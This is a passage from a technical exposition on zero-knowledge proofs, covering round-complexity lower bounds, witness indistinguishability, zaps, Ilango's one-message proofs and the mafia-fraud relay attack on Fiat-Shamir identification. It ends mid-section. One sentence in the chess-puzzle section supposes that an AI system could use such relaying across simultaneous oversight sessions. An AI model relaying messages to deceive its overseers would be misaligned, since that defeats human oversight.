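In a three-round public-coin protocol, the prover sends a message α, the verifier replies with a random string β, and the prover answers with γ. A black-box simulator M tries different values of α on a verifier V\*, then outputs a conversation (α, β, γ) that starts with one of them. M uses V\* only through its replies, so anyone can run M without a verifier by supplying the replies. Goldreich and Krawczyk turn this into an algorithm that decides whether a statement x is true.

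1. Choose M's coin tosses and t random strings β₁, …, β_t.
2. Run M on x. Each time M sends a new opening message, reply with the next unused string. If M repeats an opening, repeat the earlier reply.
3. Accept x if the honest verifier would accept the conversation that M outputs.

Suppose that x is true. Consider a dishonest verifier V_h that computes its reply by applying a hash function h to the opening message, so that β = h(α). Goldreich and Krawczyk draw h from a family whose outputs on any t different inputs are independent and uniformly random. Such a function has a short description, so V_h is efficient. The real prover sends V_h only one opening and receives a random string, as it would from the honest verifier, so the conversation is accepting with the usual high probability. M has to imitate this, so it must also output accepting conversations. M receives t independent, random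 replies from V_h, and the algorithm gives M replies with the same distribution from its list. The algorithm therefore accepts x about as often as the real verifier would.

Suppose x is false and the algorithm accepts it with probability ε. A cheating prover can then use M to fool the honest verifier. It picks a random i between 1 and t, runs M, and answers each new opening with a random string, except the i-th. It forwards that one to the honest verifier and gives M the verifier's answer. This does not affect M's behavior, because a public-coin verifier's answer is also a random string. If M's final conversation uses the i-th opening, the prover sends the γ from that conversation and the verifier accepts. This happens with probability at least ε/t. If M tries at most 1,000 openings and the algorithm accepts half the time, the prover succeeds with probability at least 1/2,000, which is impossible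 for long enough statements if the soundness error is negligible. So the algorithm almost always rejects false statements, and the problem is in BPP.

The same reasoning shows why the theorem does not apply to a single copy of the three-colouring protocol. The simulator for one copy may try a few hundred openings, which yields a cheating prover that succeeds perhaps once in a few hundred attempts. This does not contradict the protocol's soundness, because on a graph with 100 edges a cheating prover can already succeed 99 times in 100.

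If M runs in polynomial time only on average, the algorithm has to stop it early. If M takes T steps on average and the honest prover succeeds with probability at least p, the algorithm stops M after 2T/p steps. M exceeds this limit with probability at most p/2, so true statements still pass with probability about p/2.

For public-coin protocols with more rounds, the cheat must guess which of M's messages will end up in the final conversation. If M sends 1,000 messages, there are 1,000 possible guesses when the verifier asks one question, 499,500 when it asks two, and about 2.6 × 10^23 when it asks ten. For any fixed number of questions, the number of possible guesses is polynomial in t, so the cheat succeeds often enough. If the number of questions grows with the length of the statement, the number of possible guesses outgrows every polynomial, and the argument no longer works.

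Public-coin zero-knowledge protocols with slightly more than a constant number of rounds exist for all of NP if one-way functions exist, so the impossibility argument cannot extend to every number of rounds. In Manuel Blum's protocol for proving that a graph has a tour visiting every vertex once, as in the one for graph isomorphism, the verifier's question is a single coin toss. A simulator can handle a block of twenty parallel copies in about a million tries. Five blocks in sequence take 15 messages and reduce the soundness error to 2^−100, and the simulator needs about five million tries. For the error to be formally negligible, the number of blocks must grow with the length of the statement, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

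The proof needs only a small change to cover three-round protocols in which the verifier keeps its coins secret. The algorithm picks random coins instead of random replies and computes each reply from them as the honest verifier would. V_h uses h(α) as its coins. The cheating prover can still insert the honest verifier's message at position i, because M receives only the replies, not the coins.

### What the theorems leave open

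Neither theorem gives a verifier that extracts a colouring, or anything else, from the parallel protocol. In the password protocols, by contrast, the dishonest verifier obtains a bit that it could not have computed. The verifier V_h is used only to defeat simulators that treat it as a black box. A simulator that reads V_h's program can obtain h, and the proof does not show that such a simulator must fail.

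Allowing a less accurate simulation does not help. In ε-zero-knowledge, a test may distinguish the simulated view from the real one with a small but not negligible advantage, such as 1/n for a statement of length n. *On the Impossibility of Post-Quantum Black-Box Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (2021) notes that essentially the same proof rules out this weaker notion, since the simulator still has to produce accepting conversations fairly often. It also extends both bounds to simulators that may make quantum queries to the verifier.

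### Four rounds and five

Goldreich and Krawczyk concluded that a verifier in a constant-round protocol should commit to some information early and reveal it later. The verifier does this in the five-round proof for NP that Goldreich and Ariel Kahan published in 1996.

1. The prover sends the set-up for a commitment scheme.
2. The verifier commits to the edges it will ask about in all k copies.
3. The prover sends the k sets of boxes.
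4. The verifier opens its commitment and so reveals the edges.
5. The prover checks the opening and sends the keys for those edges.

The simulator first goes through steps 1 to 4 with dummy colours and reads off the edges. It then rewinds V\* to the moment before step 3 and sends boxes prepared for exactly those edges. V\* cannot switch to different edges, because it has already committed. The simulator must take extra care with a verifier that sometimes refuses to open, but it no longer has to guess k edges. Goldreich later proved that this protocol remains zero-knowledge when run in parallel.

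The verifier's commitment has to hide the edges from a prover with unlimited computing power, who could otherwise prepare the boxes to match. Such commitments exist if there are collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. They usually need a set-up message from the prover, which is why the protocol has a fifth round. Goldreich and Kahan also found a four-round version that works against verifiers without auxiliary input, since a one-message commitment can suffice in that case.

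Feige and Shamir gave a four-round argument for every problem in NP, assuming one-way permutations. Mihir Bellare, Markus Jakobsson and Moti Yung (1997) needed only one-way functions. Since the three-round bound also covers arguments, four rounds is the minimum for arguments with black-box simulators.

In 2008, Katz's *Which Languages Have 4-Round Zero-Knowledge Proofs?* settled the remaining case for proofs by showing that a problem has a four-round proof with a black-box simulator and negligible soundness error only if its complement is in MA. The complement is the same problem with true and false statements exchanged, and MA is like NP except that the algorithm checking the witness may toss coins. If the complement of an NP-complete problem were in MA, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so Goldreich and Kahan's five rounds are very probably the fewest possible for NP with black-box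 simulation.

| Rounds | Proofs with a black-box simulator | Arguments with a black-box simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only problems in BPP | Only problems in BPP |
| 4 | Graph non-isomorphism; only problems whose complement is in MA | All of NP, if one-way functions exist |
| 5 | Graph isomorphism; all of NP, if collision-resistant hash functions exist | All of NP, if one-way functions exist |

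Katz's theorem also accounts for why, in this table, the proof for non-isomorphic graphs takes four rounds while the one for isomorphic graphs takes five. The complement of non-isomorphism is isomorphism, which has a short witness and is therefore in MA, as the theorem requires for a four-round proof. Nobody knows whether non-isomorphism, the complement of isomorphism, is in MA.

To prove the theorem, Katz adapts the verifier V_h into a verifier V\*. In a four-round proof, the verifier sends α and γ, and the prover sends β and δ. V\* should draw a fresh γ for each β that the simulator tries. But γ must be consistent with the α already sent, and finding other coin tosses that lead to the same α may be infeasible. Katz therefore puts a long list of coin sequences r₁, …, r_s, all leading to the same α, into V\*'s auxiliary input. On receiving β, V\* computes i = h(β) and continues as the honest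 verifier would with the coins r_i.

The list then serves as a witness that x is false. Someone with unlimited computing power writes it down, and the checker confirms that all the sequences lead to the same α. The checker runs the simulator against this V\* for at most 5T steps, where T is the simulator's average running time, and accepts that x is false if the simulator produces no accepting conversation. Katz sets s = 50T². If x is true and the honest prover never fails, the simulator succeeds within this limit with probability at least 3/5, so a dishonest list fools the checker with probability at most 2/5. If x is false and the sequences are random, the simulator almost always fails, since otherwise it could be used to build a cheating prover.

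This works only for proofs. If α fixed the question γ, a prover with unlimited computing power could compute γ from α and prepare a cheat in advance, so α must leave several questions possible. In an argument, α can fix γ because the prover lacks the computing power to work it out. All the coin sequences would then lead to the same question, and the simulator could rewind as usual.

### Public coins and many parallel copies

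The bound on public-coin protocols covers only those with a constant number of rounds, so it left open whether one with more rounds could be zero-knowledge and stay so when many copies run in parallel. Pass, Tseng and Wikström (2011), in *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, ruled this out for black-box simulators, whatever the number of rounds.

Take a public-coin protocol with k exchanges, each consisting of one message from either side, and a soundness error of 1/2. For a statement of length n, suppose that m parallel copies are still zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator. Pass and colleagues prove that the problem is then in BPP in either of these cases:

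- The protocol is a proof and m ≥ k log² n.
- The protocol is an argument and m ≥ k² log k · log² n.

For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the number of copies is about 1,000 for proofs and 33,000 for arguments. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem concerns long statements. Conversely, a public-coin protocol that withstands m parallel copies needs at least √m rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

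For proofs, a short calculation is enough. A cheating prover that uses the simulator must again guess which k of the simulator's q requests will appear in the final conversation, and it guesses correctly with probability at least q^−k. This is tiny when there are many exchanges, but m parallel copies of a proof have a soundness error of at most 2^−m, which is smaller still when m ≥ k log² n. The cheating prover would therefore succeed more often than soundness allows.

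Arguments do not allow this calculation, because repetition cannot push their error below the chance of breaking the cryptography, so Pass and colleagues had to build a cheating prover that rarely guesses wrong. It places the honest verifier in one randomly chosen copy out of m and plays the verifier itself in all the others. Before forwarding a message to the honest verifier, it runs the simulator ahead several times to find one the simulator is likely to keep. It then reruns the simulator from that point, with new random replies in the other copies, until the final conversation includes the forwarded message. This selection skews the replies the prover invents, while the honest verifier's replies stay uniformly random. A lemma from Ran Raz's work on repeated games with two provers shows that with many copies the skew in a randomly chosen one is very small, so the mismatch hardly affects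 the simulator. The theorem holds even if both parties have registered public keys beforehand.

Public coins can still work if the number of concurrent sessions has a known limit, k. Assuming one-way functions exist, Pass and colleagues built a public-coin proof for every problem in NP. Each proof stays zero-knowledge, with a black-box simulator, in up to k concurrent sessions. In each of 2k³ exchanges, the prover commits to a random bit and the verifier replies with a random bit. Four further messages show that either the statement being proved is true or the prover's bits matched the verifier's at least k³ + k²/2 times, without revealing which.

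With k = 100, each session has 2,000,000 exchanges. A cheating prover matches 1,000,000 of them on average and needs 1,005,000, which it gets with probability at most e^−25, or about one in 70 billion. The simulator can rewind the verifier until the bits match, but forcing a match in one session may remove the chance to force one in another. It aims to force 20,000 matches per session. The other 99 sessions can remove that chance in about 99 × 20,000 = 1,980,000 exchanges, which leaves the 20,000 it needs. About half of the exchanges it can't force match by luck, so it gets about 1,010,000 matches in total and can complete the proof without a witness.

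Each session takes some four million messages. Boaz Barak had already built a constant-round, public-coin protocol that stays zero-knowledge under bounded concurrency, but it is an argument rather than a proof, and its simulator uses the verifier's code.

### Excluding every simulator

Black-box bounds rule out only proofs of zero-knowledge that use a black-box simulator, which runs the verifier without reading its program. Ruling out all simulators requires a verifier whose program doesn't help even a simulator that can read it, and the known results of this kind for three rounds depend on strong cryptographic assumptions.

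In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a method for removing interaction from public-coin protocols. A hash function replaces the verifier, and the prover computes each question itself by applying the function to the conversation so far. Researchers noticed in the late 1990s that this method conflicts with zero-knowledge. Suppose that a constant-round public-coin proof for a problem outside BPP is zero-knowledge, and consider a verifier V\* that chooses its questions with the hash function. A simulator for V\* must produce accepting conversations for true statements. It must also produce them for some false statements, since otherwise it would put the problem in BPP. The simulator can therefore act as a cheating prover against the non-interactive protocol. If some hash function makes Fiat and Shamir's method sound for all such proofs, none of them can be zero-knowledge.

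In 2017 Yael Kalai, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum constructed such a function under three assumptions. All involve hard-to-break cryptography, and two concern obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its inner workings stay hidden:

- Pseudorandom functions exist that remain secure against attackers with exponential resources.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists at a similar level of security. It makes two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike to any efficient observer.
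- A program that responds to only one secret input can be obfuscated so well that an efficient attacker has only an exponentially small chance of finding that input.

The hash function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. In a three-round public-coin proof of a false statement, each opening α has an acceptable answer for only a tiny fraction of questions β, because otherwise a prover with unlimited computing power could find the answers and cheat. The hash function therefore maps very few openings to a question that has an acceptable answer, and the obfuscation keeps a cheating prover from finding those openings.

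Under these assumptions, the parallel three-colouring protocol has no simulator of any kind, and so is not zero-knowledge, unless NP is contained in BPP. A verifier that uses the hash function ends up with a record that no efficient cheating prover could have produced for a false statement. It can use this record to convince anyone who trusts the choice of hash function, whereas the record of a zero-knowledge session convinces nobody else. A 2021 result establishes the same conclusion about three-colouring from more standard assumptions.

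The method needs public coins, because the hash function has to produce the verifier's questions. Fleischhacker, Goyal and Jain (2018) removed this restriction for three rounds in *On the Existence of Three Round Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Under essentially the same assumptions, they proved that three-round zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in BPP, even if the verifier keeps its coins secret and whatever method the simulator uses.

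The dishonest verifier V\* receives an obfuscated program as its auxiliary input and runs it. The program contains a secret key. Given an opening α, it derives coin tosses from α and the key, then outputs the question the honest verifier would ask with those coins. A simulator can read all of V\*'s code and still not learn the coins. The test that compares real and simulated conversations has the key, so it can recompute the coins and reject any conversation that the honest verifier would reject.

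Fleischhacker and colleagues then turn any three-round proof into a two-round argument. The verifier sends the obfuscated program, the prover runs it and returns the whole conversation (α, β, γ), and the verifier checks it with the key. A simulator for V\* would be a cheating prover in this argument, so the theorem follows if the argument is sound.

This is harder to prove with private coins than with public ones, because an acceptable γ may exist for every α. For example, a protocol could let the verifier privately pick a random string and accept any prover who sends it. An acceptable answer then always exists, but no prover can find it. Fleischhacker and colleagues therefore count an opening as dangerous only if the verifier would accept some γ under most of the coin sequences that fit the question β. They show that such openings are rare and that the obfuscation hides both these openings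 and which of the fitting sequences the verifier used.

The theorem is only as convincing as its obfuscation assumptions, and in 2018 nobody had built indistinguishability obfuscation from standard assumptions. It also conflicts with an earlier three-round zero-knowledge proof for NP by Matt Lepinski, which relies on an unusual assumption about what a party must know to produce certain messages. Lepinski's assumption and those behind the theorem cannot all be true, and Fleischhacker and colleagues take the theorem as a refutation of his assumption. Even someone who doubts obfuscation could not build a three-round proof without disproving one of the theorem's assumptions.

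They do not expect their technique to extend to four rounds. The technique also rules out ε-zero-knowledge proofs, and a four-round ε-zero-knowledge proof for NP exists if certain keyless hash functions do. Extending it to four rounds would therefore show that no such hash functions exist, which would surprise them.

The theorem does not apply to arguments either. *3-Message Zero Knowledge Against Human Ignorance* presents a three-round argument that is sound against uniform provers, which run one fixed program for statements of every length. A non-uniform prover may also hold advice for each length, such as two inputs that a particular hash function maps to the same output. Such a pair always exists if the inputs are longer than the outputs, even if nobody knows one.

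Two papers from February 2026 concern public-coin protocols whose errors are far too large for them to be useful on their own. Let ε_c be the probability that an honest prover fails, ε_s the soundness error and ε_z the advantage with which a test can tell the simulation from the real conversation. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* proves that one-way functions exist if every problem in NP has a three-round public-coin protocol with ε_c + ε_s + 2ε_z < 1. The proof assumes that small circuits cannot solve all NP problems, even if they only have to work for infinitely many input lengths. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* relaxes the condition to ε_c + ε_s + ε_z < 1 and allows any constant number of rounds. Errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, satisfy the second condition but not the first. Bellare, Jakobsson and Yung's four-round argument requires only one-way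 functions, so under the same assumption even such a weak three-round protocol for NP implies a four-round argument in which all three errors are negligible.

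## Witness indistinguishability and witness hiding, which survive parallel runs (1990–2025)

No black-box simulator works for the parallel three-colouring protocol unless NP is contained in BPP. In 1990 Feige and Shamir proposed witness indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee that needs no simulator. It requires only that the verifier cannot tell which of several valid witnesses the prover is using. They proved that this guarantee still holds over any number of sessions in any order, and that for suitably constructed statements it also keeps the witness secret.

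### Which witness the prover uses

Suppose a true statement x has two witnesses, u and v, and the prover is an ordinary computer that holds one of them. A protocol is witness-indistinguishable if no efficient test can distinguish a verifier V\*'s view of a session in which the prover uses u from its view of one in which the prover uses v. This must hold for every efficient V\*, every such x, u and v, and every auxiliary input y to V\*. Because y may contain both u and v, V\* must be unable to tell which one the prover used even if it already knows both.

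Every zero-knowledge protocol with an efficient prover is witness indistinguishable, because the simulator does not receive a witness. If a test outputs 1 with probability p on real views in which the prover uses a witness u, it outputs 1 with almost the same probability on simulated views. The simulated views do not depend on whether the prover holds u or another witness v for the same statement, so the test also outputs 1 with probability almost p when the prover uses v.

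A graph that contains a square can have one valid three-colouring in which two opposite corners of the square match and another in which they differ. In one copy of the three-colouring protocol, the verifier opens the two boxes at the ends of an edge and sees two different random colours, whichever colouring the prover uses.

### Changing one witness at a time

V\* may open k sessions and interleave their messages in any order. The sessions may concern different statements, and the statement in session i has two witnesses, u_i and v_i. Feige and Shamir showed that V\* cannot tell whether the provers are using all the u's or all the v's. The proof compares a series of runs, changing one witness at a time, shown here for three sessions.

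| Run | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
| 1 | v₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
| 2 | v₁ | v₂ | u₃ |
| 3 | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |

As in the proof for sequential composition, a test that distinguishes run 0 from run k with advantage δ distinguishes some neighbouring pair with advantage at least δ/k. Suppose the pair is runs 1 and 2, which differ only in session 2. A new verifier V′ has one real session with a prover that uses either u₂ or v₂. V′ runs V\* privately, relays session 2 between V\* and the real prover, and plays the prover itself in sessions 1 and 3 with v₁ and u₃, which it has as auxiliary input. Applying the test to V\*'s view then distinguishes u₂ from v₂ with advantage at least δ/k. Witness indistinguishability of a single session makes this advantage negligible, so δ must be negligible.

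The order of the messages does not matter because V′ runs V\* once, from beginning to end, without guessing a question or returning to an earlier point. The sequential proof had to put the real sessions first, but here the provers are efficient, so V′ can play any of them at any time. The theorem requires efficient provers and also assumes that the sessions use protocols from a fixed finite list.

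The parallel three-colouring protocol is therefore witness-indistinguishable, whether or not it is zero-knowledge. The lecture slides *WI and arguments for NP* state more generally that if one-message commitments exist, every problem in NP has a three-round witness-indistinguishable proof with soundness error 2^−k.

### When there is only one witness

Witness indistinguishability gives no protection when a statement has only one witness. A prover that sends the witness satisfies the definition, because there is no second witness to distinguish it from. Feige and Shamir's discrete-logarithm protocol is witness-indistinguishable for this reason, even when two parallel sessions reveal the exponent w.

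Witness indistinguishability can also fail to protect a witness when there are several. A triangle has six valid three-colourings, but they differ only in the names of the colours. A prover could publish its colouring with the colours randomly permuted without revealing which of the six it started from. For larger graphs with only one colouring up to renaming the colours, witness indistinguishability therefore does not rule out the parallel protocol revealing the whole colouring.

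### Witness hiding

What a user of such a protocol usually wants is that the verifier does not end up with a witness. Feige and Shamir call this property witness hiding. Its definition involves an efficient algorithm G that generates statements together with witnesses. A protocol is witness-hiding for G if for every efficient verifier V\* there is an efficient algorithm M, which may run V\* and G, such that

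Pr[V\* outputs a witness for x after a session on x] ≤ Pr[M outputs a witness for x] + a negligible amount,

where G chooses x at random. In cryptography, G normally produces statements whose witnesses no efficient algorithm can find, so the right side is negligible.

Witness hiding is weaker than zero-knowledge in two ways. The prover may reveal its witness for statements that G almost never produces. The protocol may also leak part of the witness, or leave the verifier with a record it can show to others. A digital signature has to leave such a record, so it cannot be zero-knowledge, but it can still hide the signer's key.

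Witness hiding alone does not guarantee that a protocol still hides the witness when run in parallel, as the discrete-logarithm protocol shows. Feige and Shamir therefore first prove that a protocol's parallel version is witness-indistinguishable, then deduce that it hides the witness. This deduction requires statements with at least two independent witnesses.

### Two keys

Rosen describes an identification scheme in which Alice publishes f(s), where f is a one-way function and s is her secret, and proves in zero knowledge that she knows s. Rosen notes that zero knowledge guarantees much more than identification needs.

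In Feige and Shamir's method, Alice draws two secrets, s₀ and s₁, and publishes x₀ = f(s₀) and x₁ = f(s₁). She keeps one of the secrets, chosen at random, and discards the other. To identify herself, she gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that she knows an input that f maps to x₀ or x₁. She can run many copies of this proof in parallel.

Suppose a dishonest verifier V\* opens as many sessions with Alice as it likes, interleaves them, and afterwards outputs a preimage of x₀ or x₁ with probability 1/100. We can then turn V\* into an algorithm that inverts f. Given a value y with an unknown preimage, the algorithm does the following.

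1. Draw a secret s′ and compute f(s′).
2. Publish y and f(s′) in random order as Alice's two values.
3. Play Alice in every session with V\*, using s′ as the witness.
4. If V\* outputs a preimage of y, return it.

V\* may favour one position, for example by outputting a preimage of the left value with probability 0.008 and of the right value with probability 0.002. Each probability is almost the same whichever secret Alice uses, because otherwise V\*'s output could be used to tell which one she used. Since y is on the left half the time, the algorithm succeeds with probability about (0.008 + 0.002)/2 = 0.005. By assumption no efficient algorithm inverts f that often, so V\* cannot exist.

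This proof would not work with only one published value. The algorithm would have to play Alice without the secret it is trying to find, so it would need a simulator. The second value gives it a real witness, which lets it take part in any number of interleaved sessions.

Some functions, such as squaring modulo a product n of two large primes, provide several witnesses without a second key. With n = 77, both 3² = 9 and 52² = 2,704 leave remainder 9, and the difference 52 − 3 = 49 shares the factor 7 with 77. If a verifier could extract a square root after a witness-indistinguishable proof, it would often get a different root from the prover's, and anyone with both roots could factor n.

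Feige and Shamir also used witness hiding to build their four-round zero-knowledge argument for NP. The verifier sets up a commitment scheme with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its owner open any box to show any colour, and proves that it knows the trapdoor. A simulator can extract the trapdoor by rewinding the verifier, then open its boxes to show different colours at the two ends of each edge the verifier names. The verifier's proof has to keep the prover from learning the trapdoor, and witness hiding is enough for that. Requiring the proof to be zero-knowledge would be circular, because designers would already need the kind of protocol they were trying to build.

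### Two rounds and one

Goldreich and Oren proved that two-round zero-knowledge is impossible outside BPP. Their proof turns the simulator into a decision procedure, so it doesn't apply to witness indistinguishability, which doesn't require a simulator. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor built two-round witness-indistinguishable proofs for NP, which they called zaps.

Zaps build on a one-message zero-knowledge proof that relies on a random string that both parties can see and neither chose. In a zap, the verifier and the prover create many such strings together.

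1. The verifier sends m random strings ρ₁, …, ρ_m, each ℓ bits long.
2. The prover picks one random string b of ℓ bits. For each i it combines b with ρ_i bit by bit (the result has a 1 wherever the two differ) and sends a one-message proof that uses the result as the shared string. It also sends b.

Suppose that the statement is false and that at most half of all shared strings allow a false proof. For any fixed b, the probability that all m strings allow one is at most 2^−m. The prover can choose among 2^ℓ values of b, so it can cheat with probability at most 2^(ℓ−m), which is 2^−100 if ℓ = 1,000 and m = 1,100. With some more strings, the bound covers all statements of a given length at once, so the verifier can reuse its message for many proofs.

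A dishonest verifier may choose the strings ρ_i as it likes, but b is random, so each combined string is random too. Each of the m proofs, taken alone, therefore hides which witness the prover used. The m combined strings are not independent, but the security argument does not need them to be, because it changes the witness in one proof at a time.

Barak, Ong and Vadhan (2005), in *Derandomization in Cryptography*, eliminated the verifier's message as well. An efficient deterministic algorithm lists possible first messages, and for every false statement at least one of them leaves the prover with no acceptable reply. The prover replies to all of them, and the verifier accepts only if every reply is valid. This amounts to running the zap many times in parallel, so it remains witness-indistinguishable. The replies form a single proof that anyone can check, and no false statement has a valid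 proof. The construction assumes that trapdoor permutations (one-way permutations that are easy to invert with a secret key) exist, and that certain problems solvable in exponential time are hard even for large nondeterministic circuits. Other one-message constructions rely on obfuscation or on algebraic structures called bilinear groups.

### A second witness that does not exist

Until 2025, nobody knew how to construct even a witness-hiding one-message proof without set-up, except with a prover and verifier that need advice nobody knows how to compute. That year, Rahul Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* gave one-message proofs that have perfect soundness and keep a large class of the consequences of zero-knowledge.

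He built on the OR proof of Feige, Lapidot and Shamir (1999), in *Multiple noninteractive zero knowledge proofs under general assumptions*. To prove that a formula φ is satisfiable, the prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that φ or some other formula ψ is satisfiable. The honest prover uses its witness for φ, and a simulator would use a witness for ψ. In the original version, ψ depends on a shared random string. It is almost certainly unsatisfiable if the string is random, but a simulator can choose the string so that ψ has a witness. (Barak's protocol, whose simulator reads the verifier's program, uses the same either-or form.)

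Without a shared string, the simulator has nothing to choose. If ψ is satisfiable, a cheating prover may be able to find its witness, and if ψ is unsatisfiable, the simulator has no witness to use. In 2020 Benjamin Kuykendall and Mark Zhandry suggested choosing an unsatisfiable ψ anyway. If ψ were satisfiable, the proof would hide the prover's witness, so any successful attack shows that ψ is unsatisfiable. But if NP differs from coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable. The proof must therefore hide the witness for at least one unsatisfiable ψ, though the argument does not show how to find it.

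Ilango found ψ by considering what a particular logical system can prove. Take ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Under one of his assumptions, an efficient algorithm can write down unsatisfiable formulas ψ₁, ψ₂, … such that ZFC has no proof of polynomial length that ψ_λ is unsatisfiable. Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the cryptography. The proofs are perfectly sound because every ψ_λ really is unsatisfiable. They have no simulator. But a short ZFC proof that there is no simulator would yield a short ZFC proof that ψ_λ is unsatisfiable, and no such proof exists. (The formulas must in fact be hard for ZFC with an added axiom that the witness-indistinguishable proof is secure.)

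This also gives protection against real attacks. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that, if a simulator exists, an efficient attacker wins a certain game with only negligible probability. Suppose also that some efficient attacker wins more often. Running the game and recording the result gives a short proof that the attacker wins. Combining the two proofs gives a short proof that no simulator exists, but ZFC has no proof of that fact that is so short. The attacker therefore cannot exist. Ilango told Scientific American that a system whose insecurity is impossible to prove is "basically secure for all practical purposes".

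His theorem covers every falsifiable property of zero-knowledge, meaning every consequence that an efficient game can test. Witness hiding is one. The game picks a random satisfiable formula, gives the attacker a proof, and checks whether the attacker returns a satisfying assignment. The theorem has three assumptions:

- One-message witness-indistinguishable proofs exist for NP.
- No logical system is optimal, even for infinitely many lengths. An optimal system would have proofs of unsatisfiability at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that there is none.
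- P = BPP, so every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient counterpart without coin tosses. Ilango uses this to turn the estimate of an attacker's success into a proof.

The first assumption is unavoidable, because witness indistinguishability is a falsifiable property. Ilango also showed that the second assumption is necessary if sufficiently secure one-to-one one-way functions exist.

The existence of a simulator is not falsifiable, since no efficient game can check it. The theorem also does not preserve deniability, because anyone who receives a one-message proof can pass it on and convince others. No single prover can have every falsifiable property, because for any fixed verifier one can define a game that the attacker wins by submitting a proof this verifier accepts, and the attacker can submit the proof it was given. The theorem avoids this problem by supplying a different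 prover for each property. Ilango conjectures that one prover, built on formulas about the consistency of a slight extension of ZFC, has every falsifiable property that arises naturally.

### Many one-message proofs at once

Ilango states no theorem about composition, but some of the difficulties disappear because the prover sends one message and never replies, so a verifier cannot use an answer from one session to choose a question in another. His definition also allows a game to run the prover many times. If a simulator existed whose output differed from a real proof by at most ε, replacing k proofs with simulated ones, one at a time, would change the attacker's chance of winning by at most kε. For a million proofs and ε = 2^−40, that is about one in a million. A game with many proofs can therefore test a falsifiable consequence of the zero-knowledge of one proof, and the theorem then supplies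 a prover for that game.

Ilango works through one protocol, which contains two proofs, one in each direction. Alice holds two bits and Bob may learn one. Bob commits to his choice, Alice commits to her bits, Bob announces his choice and proves that it matches his commitment, and Alice then reveals that bit with a proof that it matches her commitment. Showing that Bob learns nothing about the other bit requires both the secrecy of Alice's proof and the soundness of Bob's. Ilango changes the game so that Bob loses whenever he lies about his choice. This doesn't weaken the argument, because perfect soundness means that a lying Bob has no valid proof to send.

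He expects the same approach to make the zero-knowledge proofs in larger protocols non-interactive, such as protocols in which several parties compute a result from their private data. Such a protocol would keep the guarantees that a game can test but might lose those that rely on a simulator for the whole protocol. A designer would have to decide in advance which game describes the intended use, including how many proofs run together and what else the attacker can see. Designers don't have to make that decision if they run auxiliary-input zero-knowledge proofs one after another.

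## An attacker between two sessions, and non-malleable proofs (1987–2026)

Zero-knowledge, witness indistinguishability and witness hiding all limit what a verifier can learn from a prover. But an attacker who is the verifier in one session and the prover in another may not need to learn anything, because it can relay messages between the sessions so that the honest prover in one convinces the honest verifier in the other.

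An old chess puzzle works the same way. A beginner plays two grandmasters at once by post, with Black against one and White against the other. She waits for the grandmaster playing White to move, copies the move into the other game, and copies the reply back. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the beginner either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. This takes no skill, though she could not have got that result by herself. A cheating prover can copy messages between parallel runs of one protocol in the same way to keep its chance of success high. The same trick is a worry when one AI system takes part in several oversight sessions at once.

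### The restaurant and the jeweller

In the mid-1980s, Fiat and Shamir proposed an identification scheme for passports and credit cards. A centre publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes. For Alice it uses a one-way function to compute a number m from her name, address and physical description, choosing m so that it has a square root s modulo n. Alice receives s and keeps it secret. To identify herself to Bob, she shows that she knows s:

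1. Alice picks a random r and sends t = r² mod n.
2. Bob sends a random bit e.
3. Alice sends a = r if e is 0, and a = r·s mod n if e is 1.

Bob accepts if a² and t·m^e leave the same remainder when divided by n. Someone who doesn't know s can prepare for one value of e but not both, and so passes half the time. The parties therefore repeat the exchange, say 20 times.

The journalist James Gleick quoted Shamir as saying that he could go to a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and its owners would still be unable to pose as him. *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) described how the owners could do it during a single visit. Alice is about to pay in a restaurant owned by a gang while a gang member, claiming to be Alice, is buying a diamond in a jeweller's shop. His card has a radio link to the restaurant's terminal. The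 link carries Alice's t to the jeweller, the jeweller's bit back to Alice, and her answer to the jeweller. All 20 repetitions succeed. The jeweller has correctly checked that Alice knows s, but Alice is in the restaurant, and the payment for the diamond is charged to her.

The gang never learns s, so it cannot buy a second diamond after Alice has left. It also has to synchronise the two checks, which is easier if Alice visits its restaurants often. Desmedt and colleagues called the attack the mafia fraud.

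The fraud would fail if the jeweller checked the customer against the physical description that went into m. But Desmedt and colleagues point out that the scheme would then not need zero-knowledge. Alice could hand over s every time, because nobody else would match her description. In a later version by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, people choose their own secrets and no description enters the calculation, so that version is always open to the fraud.

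### Why zero-knowledge does not prevent it

In 1991, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues distinguished fraud by a past verifier in an authentication protocol from fraud by a current verifier. Zero-knowledge protects Alice if the sessions do not overlap. If a gang checks her card on Monday and visits the jeweller on Tuesday, Monday's session does not help it, because it could have run the simulator instead.

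The argument fails if the sessions overlap. When the simulator guesses e wrongly, it has to rewind the verifier. Here e comes from the jeweller, whom the gang cannot rewind, so the gang cannot use simulation to answer the jeweller's live challenge. The definition of zero-knowledge covers only what a verifier can compute after a session, not what the verifier can prove to somebody else while the session is running.

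Soundness does not help either, because the statement the jeweller accepts is true. A proof of knowledge does not help, because the extractor would rewind the gang and Alice together, and together they know s.

### Proving a related statement

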